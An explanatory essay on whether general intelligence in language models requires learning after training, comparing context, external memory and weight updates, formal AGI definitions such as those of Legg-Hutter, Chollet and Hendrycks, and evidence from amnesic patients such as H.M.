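# Does general intelligence in language models require learning after training?

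## What it means for a model to learn after training

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in its network influences the others. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs become useful. The developer then releases the model and usually stops changing it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in the AI publication Transformer, notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

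A frozen model is one whose weights don't change while people use it. It can still get better at a task as it works, because it can read what happened earlier, consult saved notes and run programs saved in earlier sessions. People often conflate the question of whether general intelligence requires this kind of improvement with the question of whether it also requires the weights to change.

The dispute depends partly on what "learning" means. Transformer uses the word strictly, for updates to a model's weights. Under that definition a frozen model never learns, however it behaves, so the definition settles the dispute without any evidence. A broader definition is more useful here. Learning in deployment is improvement caused by experience after training has ended, whatever medium stores it. Whether the medium matters is then an empirical question.

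### An agent and an unfamiliar database

A task from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes a good running example. An agent has to answer questions about a database of Amazon product reviews without being told how the database is laid out. Its ten tables cover office products, electronics and musical instruments, and the researchers disguised the names. Electronics reviews, for example, are in a table called `g2_reviews`, where a column called `vrf` marks verified purchases. Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices for the other two groups are in dollars. The agent finds all this out by querying the database, and it may make up to fifteen queries before it answers each question.

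Suppose that on Monday someone asks an agent how many verified electronics purchases are in a database. If the agent is new to the database, it needs two or three queries to find the right table and column. When a similar question comes in on Tuesday, the agent needs only one query if it has kept what it found on Monday.

A harness could keep those discoveries overnight. It is the software around the model that controls what text the model receives, what is saved and which tools are available. The model needs a harness to act, because by itself it only turns text into text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes the core of a harness as a loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a harness more loosely as the system that enables a model to act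 as an agent. A tool is a program that the harness can run at the model's request. Here the model writes a query, the harness passes it to the database, and the result is added to the model's next input.

That text, called the context, holds the instructions, the question, the descriptions of the tools, the earlier queries with their results, and the answer so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model was trained on. Its length is limited and is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Current Claude models take up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

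The agent can therefore improve within Monday. By the fifth question, its context contains most of what it needs to know about the layout, so it can stop searching for tables. This is in-context learning, improvement that comes from material in the context while the weights stay fixed. The improvement can be lost overnight. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session on the company's managed agent service starts with a fresh context by default, and what the agent learned is gone when the session ends.

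### Two routes from Monday to Tuesday

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the behaviour of a language model as a policy, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$. A policy assigns a probability to each possible output. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the context. If $x$ is the question, Monday's answer is a draw from

$$y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c).$$

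If the question and the model's architecture stay the same, Tuesday's distribution of answers can differ from Monday's only if $c$ has changed to some $c'$, $\theta$ has changed to some $\theta'$, or both. Experience can therefore affect later behaviour only by changing $c$ or $\theta$.

External memory is part of the context route, not a third route. It consists of notes, files, skills and programs that the harness saves outside the model and can read back later. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model accesses storage only by asking the application to view, create or edit a file, and the application carries out the request and returns the text. On Tuesday our agent lists its memory directory and reads in Monday's note that electronics is group `g2` with prices in cents, and the note becomes part of $c'$. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up a library of skills, starts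 from the premise that with $\theta$ fixed, all adaptation must come from the input.

Saved programs make it slightly harder to say whether a model has learned. If an agent writes a script on Monday that converts every price to dollars, the conversion on Tuesday happens outside the model, whose context only has to mention that the script exists. The whole system has gained an ability, while the model has less to do. Anyone who asks whether "the model" learned should say whether the script counts as part of it.

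Keeping experience in the context requires no training, and the agent can use a discovery on the very next question. But as experience accumulates, old and new material must share limited space. The harness also sends the whole window again at every turn, so Monday's transcript adds to the processing for each turn on Tuesday. Answers can also get worse, since accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

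One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter version. In the procedure Anthropic describes, the application holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarise the conversation, replaces the conversation with the summary and then passes the message on. Compaction keeps a single conversation going, whereas written memory carries details into a new one. Both can lose important details. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the field, that a summary can undo an improvement without anyone noticing because it leaves out the reason for the improvement. In the database example, a summary that kept "prices are in cents" but dropped "for electronics only" would lead the model to read the price of every office chair as a hundredth of its true value.

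Changing a model's weights requires suitable data and a lot of computation to work out how each weight should move. The change takes up no room in the context and lasts until a later update disturbs it. An update that helps with one task can damage performance on others, and researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories, with no means of distinguishing between them. The quirks of one company's database hardly belong in those shared weights. A partial solution is to leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, which according to Transformer takes up only about as much storage as a short phone video. Mirtaheri and colleagues use such an adapter in their experiments, and it persists from task to task.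 Updating weights therefore does not have to involve retraining the whole model or changing it for other users.

Hou and colleagues arrange the media in layers, with weights innermost, external memory in the middle and context outermost. Each layer outward is easier to write to and easier for a person to inspect, but it holds less and recall from it is less stable. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between "slow" weights, which hold long-lived behaviour, and a "fast" context that can change with every task.

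### Continual learning, old and new

Continual learning means learning from a stream of experience over time while keeping what was learned earlier. In the narrower, classical version of the problem, a model learns tasks one after another, each with its own data, and at task $k$ it can no longer freely use the data from tasks 1 to $k-1$. The aim is to fit task $k$ while keeping the total expected error over all $k$ tasks low. Hou and colleagues observe that this formulation implicitly assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the weights store the result, and that the updates come from gradients computed on data someone has supplied.

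Newer work drops some or all of those assumptions. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the problem as increasing competence while the world changes. Its formal set-up allows any update between stages: new weights, an edited prompt, a write to external memory, an added adapter, or no change.

The phrase "as the world changes" adds a requirement. Halfway through the task, Asawa and colleagues alter the database. The electronics table gains a second price column with updated prices while the old column remains, and one of the musical instruments tables loses rows and gets the suffix `_legacy`. After these changes, an agent that trusts its old notes will do worse on some questions than one that starts afresh. Storing experience therefore counts as learning only if the experience helps the agent, and sometimes the agent has to discard part of it.

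An answer can also improve without any learning. The harness could have the model attempt Tuesday's question twenty times and take the most common answer. Hou and colleagues exclude this sort of extra computation from continual learning because it usually leaves the system unchanged after the query. Wednesday's question would then take just as much computation.

### Three claims about necessity, one about sufficiency

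Someone who holds that general intelligence requires continual learning could mean any of these:

1. Some learning after training is necessary.
2. The learning must persist across sessions.
3. The learning must change the weights.

An agent that gets faster over the course of Monday meets the first claim's requirement. To meet the persistence requirement, it must still be faster on Tuesday, in a new session. To meet the requirement for changed weights, it must keep some of the gain without access to Monday's transcript, notes or scripts.

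If general intelligence requires persistence or changed weights, then it requires some learning after training. But persistence and weight change can occur separately. Notes persist without any change to the weights, while In-place TTT, a method included in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, changes weights as it processes an input and resets them before the next. So showing that a capable agent must remember last week does not show that its weights must change, though the argument is often used that way. Much of the public debate since 2025 about whether a model could learn a job fails to distinguish the two requirements.

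Hou and colleagues hold that a general intelligence must update its knowledge as the world changes, build up skills and consolidate memory across sessions, which amounts to the first two claims. They accept memory files and skill libraries as proper places to keep what a system has learned. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, come closer to requiring weight change. They argue that a frozen model cannot adapt to fundamental shifts in its data or in what users need, and that an external store of separate items either grows without bound or gets compressed until it loses something critical. They propose distilling the long-term memory into the weights at infrequent intervals. Theirs is a position paper, and a defender of frozen models would dispute the claim that such models cannot adapt to these shifts.

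That defender holds a fourth claim, that context and external memory are sufficient, with the weights frozen, for whatever learning general intelligence requires. The claim covers only learning, because a weak model remains weak even with perfect memory. If the claim is true, weight change is not necessary. The other two necessity claims could still be true, since an agent may need to learn, and to still remember a week later what it learned, and do both with files.

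Tiwari and colleagues report that adapting through context alone typically cannot match the gains from updating weights, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* finds prompt-based methods insufficient under most of the kinds of change it examines. Both studies rely largely on Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion weights and is small compared with the leading systems of 2026. Their results count against the methods and models tested, but they don't show that no model with frozen weights could adapt well enough, because a stronger model might take better notes and make better use of them.

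### Did the agent learn anything?

On Tuesday, the agent answers correctly with one query instead of the three it used on Monday. Asawa and colleagues score a correct answer by the fraction of the fifteen-query budget left unused, so the agent's score rises from 0.80 to 0.93. The higher score alone may not mean that the agent learned something about the database.

The prompt may instead have drawn out a skill the model already had. Suppose Monday's note contained only the advice to check the units before comparing prices. Any competent model has seen that advice many times in training, so the note would only trigger behavior it had already learned. Researchers call this task recognition, in contrast to task learning, where the model acquires a rule it did not have before. A note that electronics prices are in cents looks more like task learning, since the researchers changed the units themselves.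 The `vrf` column is less clear, because a model that has seen thousands of databases might well guess that the letters stand for "verified".

An agent's score could rise from Monday to Tuesday because Monday's notes supplied a missing fact, because they prompted a habit it already had, or because Tuesday's questions were easier. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to run the same agent again on Tuesday's questions with nothing carried over from Monday, and to use questions that depend on facts its training could not have supplied.

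## What definitions of general intelligence require

Whether a frozen model could count as generally intelligent depends partly on the definition of general intelligence, which researchers disagree about. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can, rather than a single task such as playing chess. Some definitions are based on how well a system performs, and others on how efficiently it learns. A few include learning in a list of abilities to test.

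### Reward across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through the definitions that psychologists had given and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom have since been senior researchers at Google DeepMind, then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action $a$, and together they produce a history:

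$$o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 o_3 r_3 \ldots$$

The agent, written $\pi$, is a function. It takes the history so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action. Its "universal intelligence" is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten bits to describe has a weight of $1/1024$, and each further bit halves the weight. So an agent scores highly if it does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so nobody could run $\Upsilon$ as a test.

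The weights on environments follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of the razor. Other weights might rank agents differently, but they would not change the definition of an agent, which is the part relevant to frozen models.

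The agent is a fixed function from its history to its actions. A frozen language model, written earlier as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, fits this description once the history is in its context $c$. So does a system that retrains its weights every night. Its weights on any given day follow from its starting weights, its training procedure and what has happened since, so the whole arrangement, retraining included, is one function of the history. If the frozen model and the retrained one would act alike after every possible history, they have the same $\Upsilon$. (Once the history outgrows the context, notes or compaction have to stand in for the older parts.)

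Even AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, follows a rule that never changes. It weighs every environment in $E$ by simplicity and fit with the history, then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No one can build AIXI, because it relies on $K$, which is uncomputable.

Using the history matters a great deal to an agent's universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a crude learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats the best one. The crude learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess. An agent that looks further back does better still. In one of their examples, the environment gives a reward only when the agent alternates between "up" and "down", which it can't do reliably without knowing its own previous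 action.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent plays a game with two levers for 100 rounds. One lever pays 1 every round, the other pays 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. (To respect the cap on total reward, divide all the payoffs by 100. Nothing below depends on it.)

If a policy ignores history, each pull has an even chance of being on the paying lever, whether the policy always pulls left, tosses a coin each round or follows any other schedule. Its expected total reward is therefore $100 \times \tfrac12 = 50$.

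Now take a policy that pulls left first, then stays with a lever that has just paid and switches away from one that hasn't. If left is the paying lever, it earns 100. If not, it loses the first round and earns 99. It therefore expects

$$\tfrac12 \times 100 + \tfrac12 \times 99 = 99.5 .$$

No policy can beat this rule, because the first pull is a guess. The rule could be written down before the game and would be the same after round 100. Only the history changes between the first round and the second, by one entry. A frozen model with "left paid nothing" in its context therefore has everything it needs to choose the next pull.

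Learning accounts for the gap of 49.5 in this game, and prior skill can't close it. A policy that ignores history stays at 50 however much it was trained, because training could not have revealed which lever gives the reward this time.

The same game can be used to measure the value of persistent memory. If we divide the 100 rounds into sessions and wipe the agent's memory after each one, without changing the levers, every session begins with a new guess that loses half a point on average. The expected total is 99 points with two sessions of fifty rounds, 95 with ten sessions of ten, and 50 with a hundred sessions of one. How much the agent needs to remember from earlier sessions therefore depends on how much it can do in one session. A one-line note that it can read at the start of each session brings the expected total back to 99.5.

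### Block's lookup table

If only histories and actions count, an agent could consist entirely of a lookup table. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described such a machine, which holds a conversation by looking up its replies in an impossibly large list. Legg and Hutter consider it as an objection to their own definition. The machine could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it, but it seems to have no real intelligence.

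For the lever game, the table would have one line for every possible history of pulls and payoffs, with the next pull beside it. Each round can go four ways (left or right, paid or unpaid), so 100 rounds require $(4^{100}-1)/3$ lines, or about $5 \times 10^{59}$. If the entries agree with the stay-or-switch rule, the table's expected total is also 99.5. An observer would see the table identify which lever pays, although its entries never change and whoever filled them in did all the reasoning.

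Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine solves a huge range of problems, it makes no difference to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. Anyone who finds this unsatisfying has to add a condition about what goes on inside the machine. Requiring its contents to change with experience would be an odd choice, because a table that overwrote some of its own lines every night would seem no more intelligent. The table's problem is its lack of economy. The stay-or-switch rule does in a sentence what the table does in $10^{59}$ lines, and it still works in round 101, when the table has run out. A frozen language model resembles the rule more than the table to the extent that it can handle inputs nobody prepared an answer for. Block's machine gives a reason to distrust purely behavioural definitions, but not to require weight updates.

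### Efficiency at acquiring skills

François Chollet does put a condition on how a system comes by its abilities. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy as much of it as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks. With the subscripts for the system left out, the formula is

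$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{\text{Priors}_T + \text{Exp}_{T,C}} \right].$$

$T$ is a task, $\omega_T$ is how much we value it, and $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. $C$ is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and $P_C$ is the probability of that course. Most of the work is in the fraction:

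- $GD$, the generalisation difficulty, runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the solution that still has to be worked out by someone who already has the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice cases.
- $\text{Priors}$ is the share of the solution that the system had before it began.
- $\text{Exp}$ is the amount of relevant new information that practice supplied.

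Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first started with priors of 0.1 and needed 0.2 of experience, so its fraction is $0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2$. The second started with priors of 0.5 and needed 0.5 of experience, so its fraction is $0.6/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6$. The task therefore adds less than a third as much to the second system's intelligence, despite their equal skill.

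Chollet's definition seems at first to rule out frozen models. He separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it generates, and describes a skill program as a frozen version of what the system can do at a task. In his example of a neural network that plays a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system, and the trained network, running with fixed weights, is a skill program. On that reading, a frozen model is a product of intelligence but is not itself intelligent.

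But Chollet's formal definition of an intelligent system is wider than the example. The system has three parts: a state, a procedure that generates skill programs from the state, and a procedure that updates the state after feedback. The state can be any string of bits, such as a network's weights, the text in a context window or a directory of notes. A frozen model that reads its notes, acts on them and adds what it has found out has all three parts. The definition therefore requires learning but doesn't specify where the learning is stored. Chollet's formula also doesn't require the system to keep what it learns between tasks. For simplicity, he has it start each new task with a blank state, though he says the set-up extends readily to lifelong learning.

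Chollet's paper introduced the ARC puzzles, and the organisation ARC Prize now runs the benchmarks that grew out of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The word "any" makes this definition more demanding than Chollet's formula. People acquire some skills in minutes, but others, such as surgery, take years. To acquire the slow ones, a system that works in sessions would have to carry its progress from one session to the next. The definition doesn't specify how that progress must be stored. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra used a harness that carried its notes or earlier reasoning forward, and it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

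Some dispute that efficiency is the essence of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, calls efficiency a manifestation of intelligence and doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet himself doesn't offer his definition as the "one true" one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns against tying his definition to the ARC benchmarks, which might end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. It adds that definitions based on performance can instead be so loose that existing systems trivially pass.

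### Lists of human abilities

The best-known performance definition comes from *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which grades systems by how well they perform and how general they are. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, describes five levels of performance above a Level 0 for software comparable to a calculator. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks, which involve thinking about one's own thinking. According to the summary, such a system can learn new skills and tell when to ask a person for more information. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the paper's 2025 update rates current systems as "emerging" AGI and not yet "competent".

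Grading by performance and generality therefore treats learning as one ability among several. A model with frozen weights can meet this requirement by picking up a new skill from its context, because the grading doesn't depend on where the skill is stored.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI more strictly, as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of data on human cognitive tests. Each ability is worth 10% of an AGI score, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

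Both scored 0% on long-term memory storage. In one test, an evaluator introduces the AI to several fictional people and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, asks which one is the botanist. In another, the evaluator teaches it an invented cipher and later asks for a message in that cipher. In every test, the questions must come in a new session, and external tools such as internet search must be off.

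These rules almost guarantee a zero for a frozen model on its own. Its weights don't change between the lesson and the question, and the new session removes the lesson from its context, so it has no record of the botanist's name. The same would be true of a far more capable frozen model, which could therefore score at most 90% overall.

The verdict is less certain for a model with a notes file, because it depends on whether the file counts as part of the AI or as an external tool. Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention notes in the rule, but they criticize substitutes for memory in general. They describe long contexts and document retrieval as "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. They say that relying on long contexts is inefficient and expensive, and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated material. These are claims about engineering, so better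 harnesses could prove them wrong. They suggest that a real solution might be a module, such as a LoRA adapter, that continually adjusts the weights, but they don't rule out other solutions. If an evaluator excludes notes, though, the model can get the points only through some lasting change inside it.

The weighting is also open to dispute. Storage counts for ten points, the same as speed, yet Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall and nothing for storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia". Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions whether anyone could call such a system generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with geometric means, so that a high score in one area can't make up for a low score in another. GPT-5 scores 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory, which gives an ordinary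 average of 43.8 and a geometric mean of 1.9. Taking the geometric mean of the ten abilities would make storage necessary for any respectable score. But it would make every other ability necessary too, including auditory processing, and nobody thinks that deaf people lack general intelligence. Singling out memory requires a separate argument that the other abilities depend on it.

### Is a large enough stock of skills enough?

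Some critics of current models hold that no collection of frozen skills, however large, amounts to general intelligence. They argue that what we ordinarily call a skill includes the ability to adapt. A professional at StarCraft II, a strategy game whose tactics keep evolving, may lose a few games to an entirely new strategy before finding an answer, and we assume this ability when we say that someone can play. A high score on a fixed test does not show that a frozen system can adapt in this way, as most occupations require because their demands change.

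The critics' main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that reached the top league of StarCraft II after imitating 971,000 human games and then playing itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played sixteen hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so even on that absurd assumption, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. AlphaStar also stopped learning when its training ended. Some leading players suspect that its win rate levelled off because the top league is small, and the same people faced it repeatedly until they worked out how to beat it. The critics would bet on AlphaStar to win a best-of-five match, but on the human to win a best-of-hundred spread over a month.

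The AlphaStar argument combines two complaints, that AlphaStar learned slowly in training and that it didn't adapt afterwards. A slow process can produce a quick learner, as evolution did with people, so the figure of 2,500 is weak evidence of how fast a trained model learns from its context. The second complaint is stronger, but it applies better to AlphaStar than to a language model, which can read an account of the last five games before it starts the sixth.

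Defenders of frozen models can also argue that a broad enough set of skills may be enough for every task people want done. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and abilities someone has built up, from fluid intelligence, the flexible capacity to deal with new problems. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* suggests that language models have very weak fluid intelligence for their level of skill, but that patterns learned in training still make them surprisingly good at many tasks. Much human work also relies mainly on existing knowledge and skills. For example, an accountant who learned nothing new this year could still do most of this year's accounts.

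*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) similarly distinguishes the useful structure a system has, $C_u$, from how efficiently it gains more. It defines acquisition efficiency as $\Delta C_u / W_{\text{diss}}$, the useful structure a system gains divided by the work it dissipates while gaining it. A deployed system that has stopped learning gains no structure, so its acquisition efficiency is zero. It still has the structure it built up earlier, which the paper counts as intelligence.

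The defence is stronger if the stock includes skills for handling novelty. The stay-or-switch rule is a frozen skill that lets an agent find the paying lever. The agent with the unfamiliar review database learned in training how to explore a database, and it uses that knowledge to discover that electronics prices are in cents. An agent can therefore adapt using frozen skills, as long as it can see what has just happened.

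If it can't, the defence fails, because an agent with every skill but no access to its history still expects 50 from the levers. A large stock of skills might make weight updates unnecessary and could shorten much of the learning on the job, but it can't replace information that didn't exist or wasn't available during training. How much of this information real work requires is an empirical question, and people who think the world is too large to learn in advance expect it to require a great deal.

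### Required by definition or by the task

| Definition | Some learning after training | Persistence across sessions | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Wherever the history reveals something useful | Wherever old information still matters | Not required |
| Chollet | Required | Not required | Not required |
| ARC Prize | Required | For skills too slow to acquire in one session | Not required |
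| Morris and colleagues | Required, as one ability among many | Not specified | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Required | Required for a full score | Only if notes count as an external tool and no other internal store will do |

Four of the five definitions make learning necessary by stipulation. Under Chollet's definition, a system incapable of learning lacks intelligence. This conclusion follows from the definition and not from an experiment, so people who reject the definition have no reason to accept it. The same is true of the missing ten points in the score of Hendrycks and colleagues.

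Legg and Hutter's definition requires learning because it sums an agent's performance over every computable environment. In a vast number of these, as in the lever game, an agent has to find something out before it can do well. A definition that used a narrower set of environments might not require learning. If training had already covered everything that mattered in each one, a policy that ignored its history could earn the maximum reward.

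## People who cannot form new memories

Writers on language models often compare them to people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form lasting memories of events after a brain injury. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the models "a bit like a coworker with Anterograde amnesia" in a post quoted by the newsletter Latent Space, because they don't build lasting expertise after training. The comparison suggests a way to test the claim that general intelligence requires learning that persists across sessions. If people who can't keep new memories are still generally intelligent, either the claim is false or the learning that matters is a kind they haven't lost.

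### Henry Molaison

The best-known case is Henry Molaison, an American factory worker whom researchers called H.M. to protect his privacy. He had suffered epileptic seizures since he was ten, and by 27 he could no longer work. In an experimental operation on September 1, 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe, which lies behind the temple, on both sides of H.M.'s brain. This took out much of the hippocampus, whose importance for memory became clear largely through this case.

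The operation controlled the epilepsy, but within days H.M. could not remember what he had eaten for breakfast or find his way around the hospital. The psychologist Brenda Milner, who studied him for many years, recalled in an autobiographical chapter for the Society for Neuroscience that Scoville was the only staff member he recognised, because the two had met long before the operation.

Milner first tested H.M. in April 1955. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had just been talking to another doctor, but he denied that anyone had spoken to him. Yet he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, up from 104 shortly before the operation. (Milner's later account gives the score after the operation as 117.) Milner thought the score rose because H.M. was having fewer seizures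 and taking less medication. He showed no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning on a long series of further tests.

H.M.'s memory quotient, the score on a companion test of memory, was only 67. He scored zero on the part that required learning pairs of unrelated words, however often he practised. Scoville had done similar operations on psychiatric patients. One woman, whose hippocampus he had spared, scored 122 for intelligence and 125 for memory. A doctor with the same pattern of memory loss as H.M. scored 122 for intelligence and 70 for memory. The doctor had been in his current hospital for six weeks but believed that he had arrived the night before.

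H.M.'s intelligence also lasted. His IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies, according to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, a study of his use of language.

### What amnesic patients can still learn

H.M. could keep something in mind for as long as he attended to it. He once held on to the number 584 for at least fifteen minutes by combining and recombining its digits in an elaborate scheme. As soon as his attention shifted to a new topic, he forgot the whole episode. In less than a minute, he forgot simple shapes and other things he couldn't put into words.

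Milner wondered whether long practice might work where a single exposure had failed, so she spent three days teaching H.M. two tasks. One was a maze with 28 choice points, which he had to trace with a stylus. He never learned it, because by the time he reached the end he had forgotten the beginning. The other was mirror drawing, in which he had to trace a path between the double outlines of a five-pointed star while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. Everyone tends to move the wrong way at the points, then slowly improves. H.M. made 30 attempts over the three days, and his learning curve looked like anyone else's. After the last attempt, he did not remember ever having done the task before.

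*Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) found that H.M. still had the skill after a year. The patients in the study could also apply it to a new pattern as well as healthy people could, so their learning went beyond a single sequence of movements.

Facts were much harder for H.M. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* (Duff, Covington and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which he and seven healthy people studied eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". The healthy people learned them in 7.3 trials on average. H.M. had learned none after 20 trials, and the researchers estimated that he would have needed 335. In a later study, however, he picked out some of the people who had become famous since his operation, though he might not know whether a person he recognized as famous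 was a man or a woman.

Amnesic patients can learn new material much better if it connects with what they already know. Duff and colleagues report a game in which four patients described abstract figures to a spouse or friend, who arranged matching cards. The patients came up with labels such as "siesta man", for a figure that looked like someone lying against a tree. Over repeated rounds they needed fewer words and less time, and they improved as fast as healthy players. They still had the benefit six months later. When the partners made up the labels instead, the patients learned little, probably because these labels seemed arbitrary to them. A fact such as "this table's price column is in cents" is arbitrary in the same way.

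### Growing up with amnesia

H.M. had 27 years of normal learning before he lost the ability to remember new events. His case therefore shows that intelligence can survive the loss of that ability, but not that it can develop without it. Vargha-Khadem and colleagues (1997), in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*, came closer to testing whether it can develop that way. They described three young people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The damage had occurred at birth in one case, by the age of four in another and at nine in the third. None of them could properly remember everyday events, yet all three had attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were low-average to average.

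Researchers now use the term developmental amnesia for cases like these, where early damage severely impairs memory for events (episodic memory) but memory for facts and meanings (semantic memory) develops fairly normally. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) reports results for 18 people with the condition. Their average IQ was 95, close to the population average of 100, but their average memory quotient was 61, compared with 108 for matched controls. They did very well on tests of vocabulary and of matching pictures by meaning.

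The best-documented case is a man known as Jon, who was born at 26 weeks and whose hippocampus is about half the normal size on each side. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, a study of what amnesic people can imagine, gives his IQ as 114. Jon often visits a London laboratory and usually takes the lift up from the nearby underground station. One day the lift was out of order and he climbed 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had come up in the lift. The researchers asked how he knew, and he replied, "I always take the lift!" He had learned his usual routine from visits he couldn't recall, but within an hour of climbing the steps he had no memory of it.

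Jon learns facts slowly but keeps them. In one experiment, controls could reliably recall new facts after three presentations, while Jon could recall only half of them after six. Twelve weeks after the first session, however, the controls had forgotten so much that the gap had almost closed. Jon remembered 17% of the facts from the first session and 33% of those from the second, compared with 20% and 41% for the controls.

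Researchers disagree about what the children had lost. Larry Squire and Stuart Zola argued that the children may have kept enough episodic memory to learn facts slowly and laboriously. Tulving and Markowitsch (1998) argued in *Episodic and Declarative Memory* that people can learn facts without remembering the occasions on which they learned them. The scans don't show which view is right. The three patients' hippocampi were between 43% and 61% of normal volume, so some tissue was left, but Duff and colleagues cite an estimate that a loss of around 40% may mean that nearly all the neurons are gone. On either view, the children could still retain new facts from one day to the next.

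### Persistence and intelligence

Scoville and Milner concluded that H.M. had "no impairment of personality or general intelligence". They meant the ability that IQ tests measure, but an IQ test is poor at detecting what H.M. had lost because it doesn't depend on remembering work from the week before. He took the test in a short period, could use vocabulary and arithmetic he had learned before 1953, and could finish each problem before he forgot it.

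Longer projects do depend on forming new memories. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* describes a doctoral student who became amnesic after brain inflammation. He had a verbal IQ of 116 and normal language and perception, but he had to give up his PhD because of his memory. A similar question is whether an amnesic person could keep an ordinary job.

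Hendrycks and colleagues count long-term memory storage as one component of AGI. People who share this view can accept all these results and say that H.M. lacked most of that component. The results are harder to reconcile with the view that a mind without persistent memory has no general intelligence at all, because that would mean H.M. had none, even though he could reason about almost any subject a psychologist put to him.

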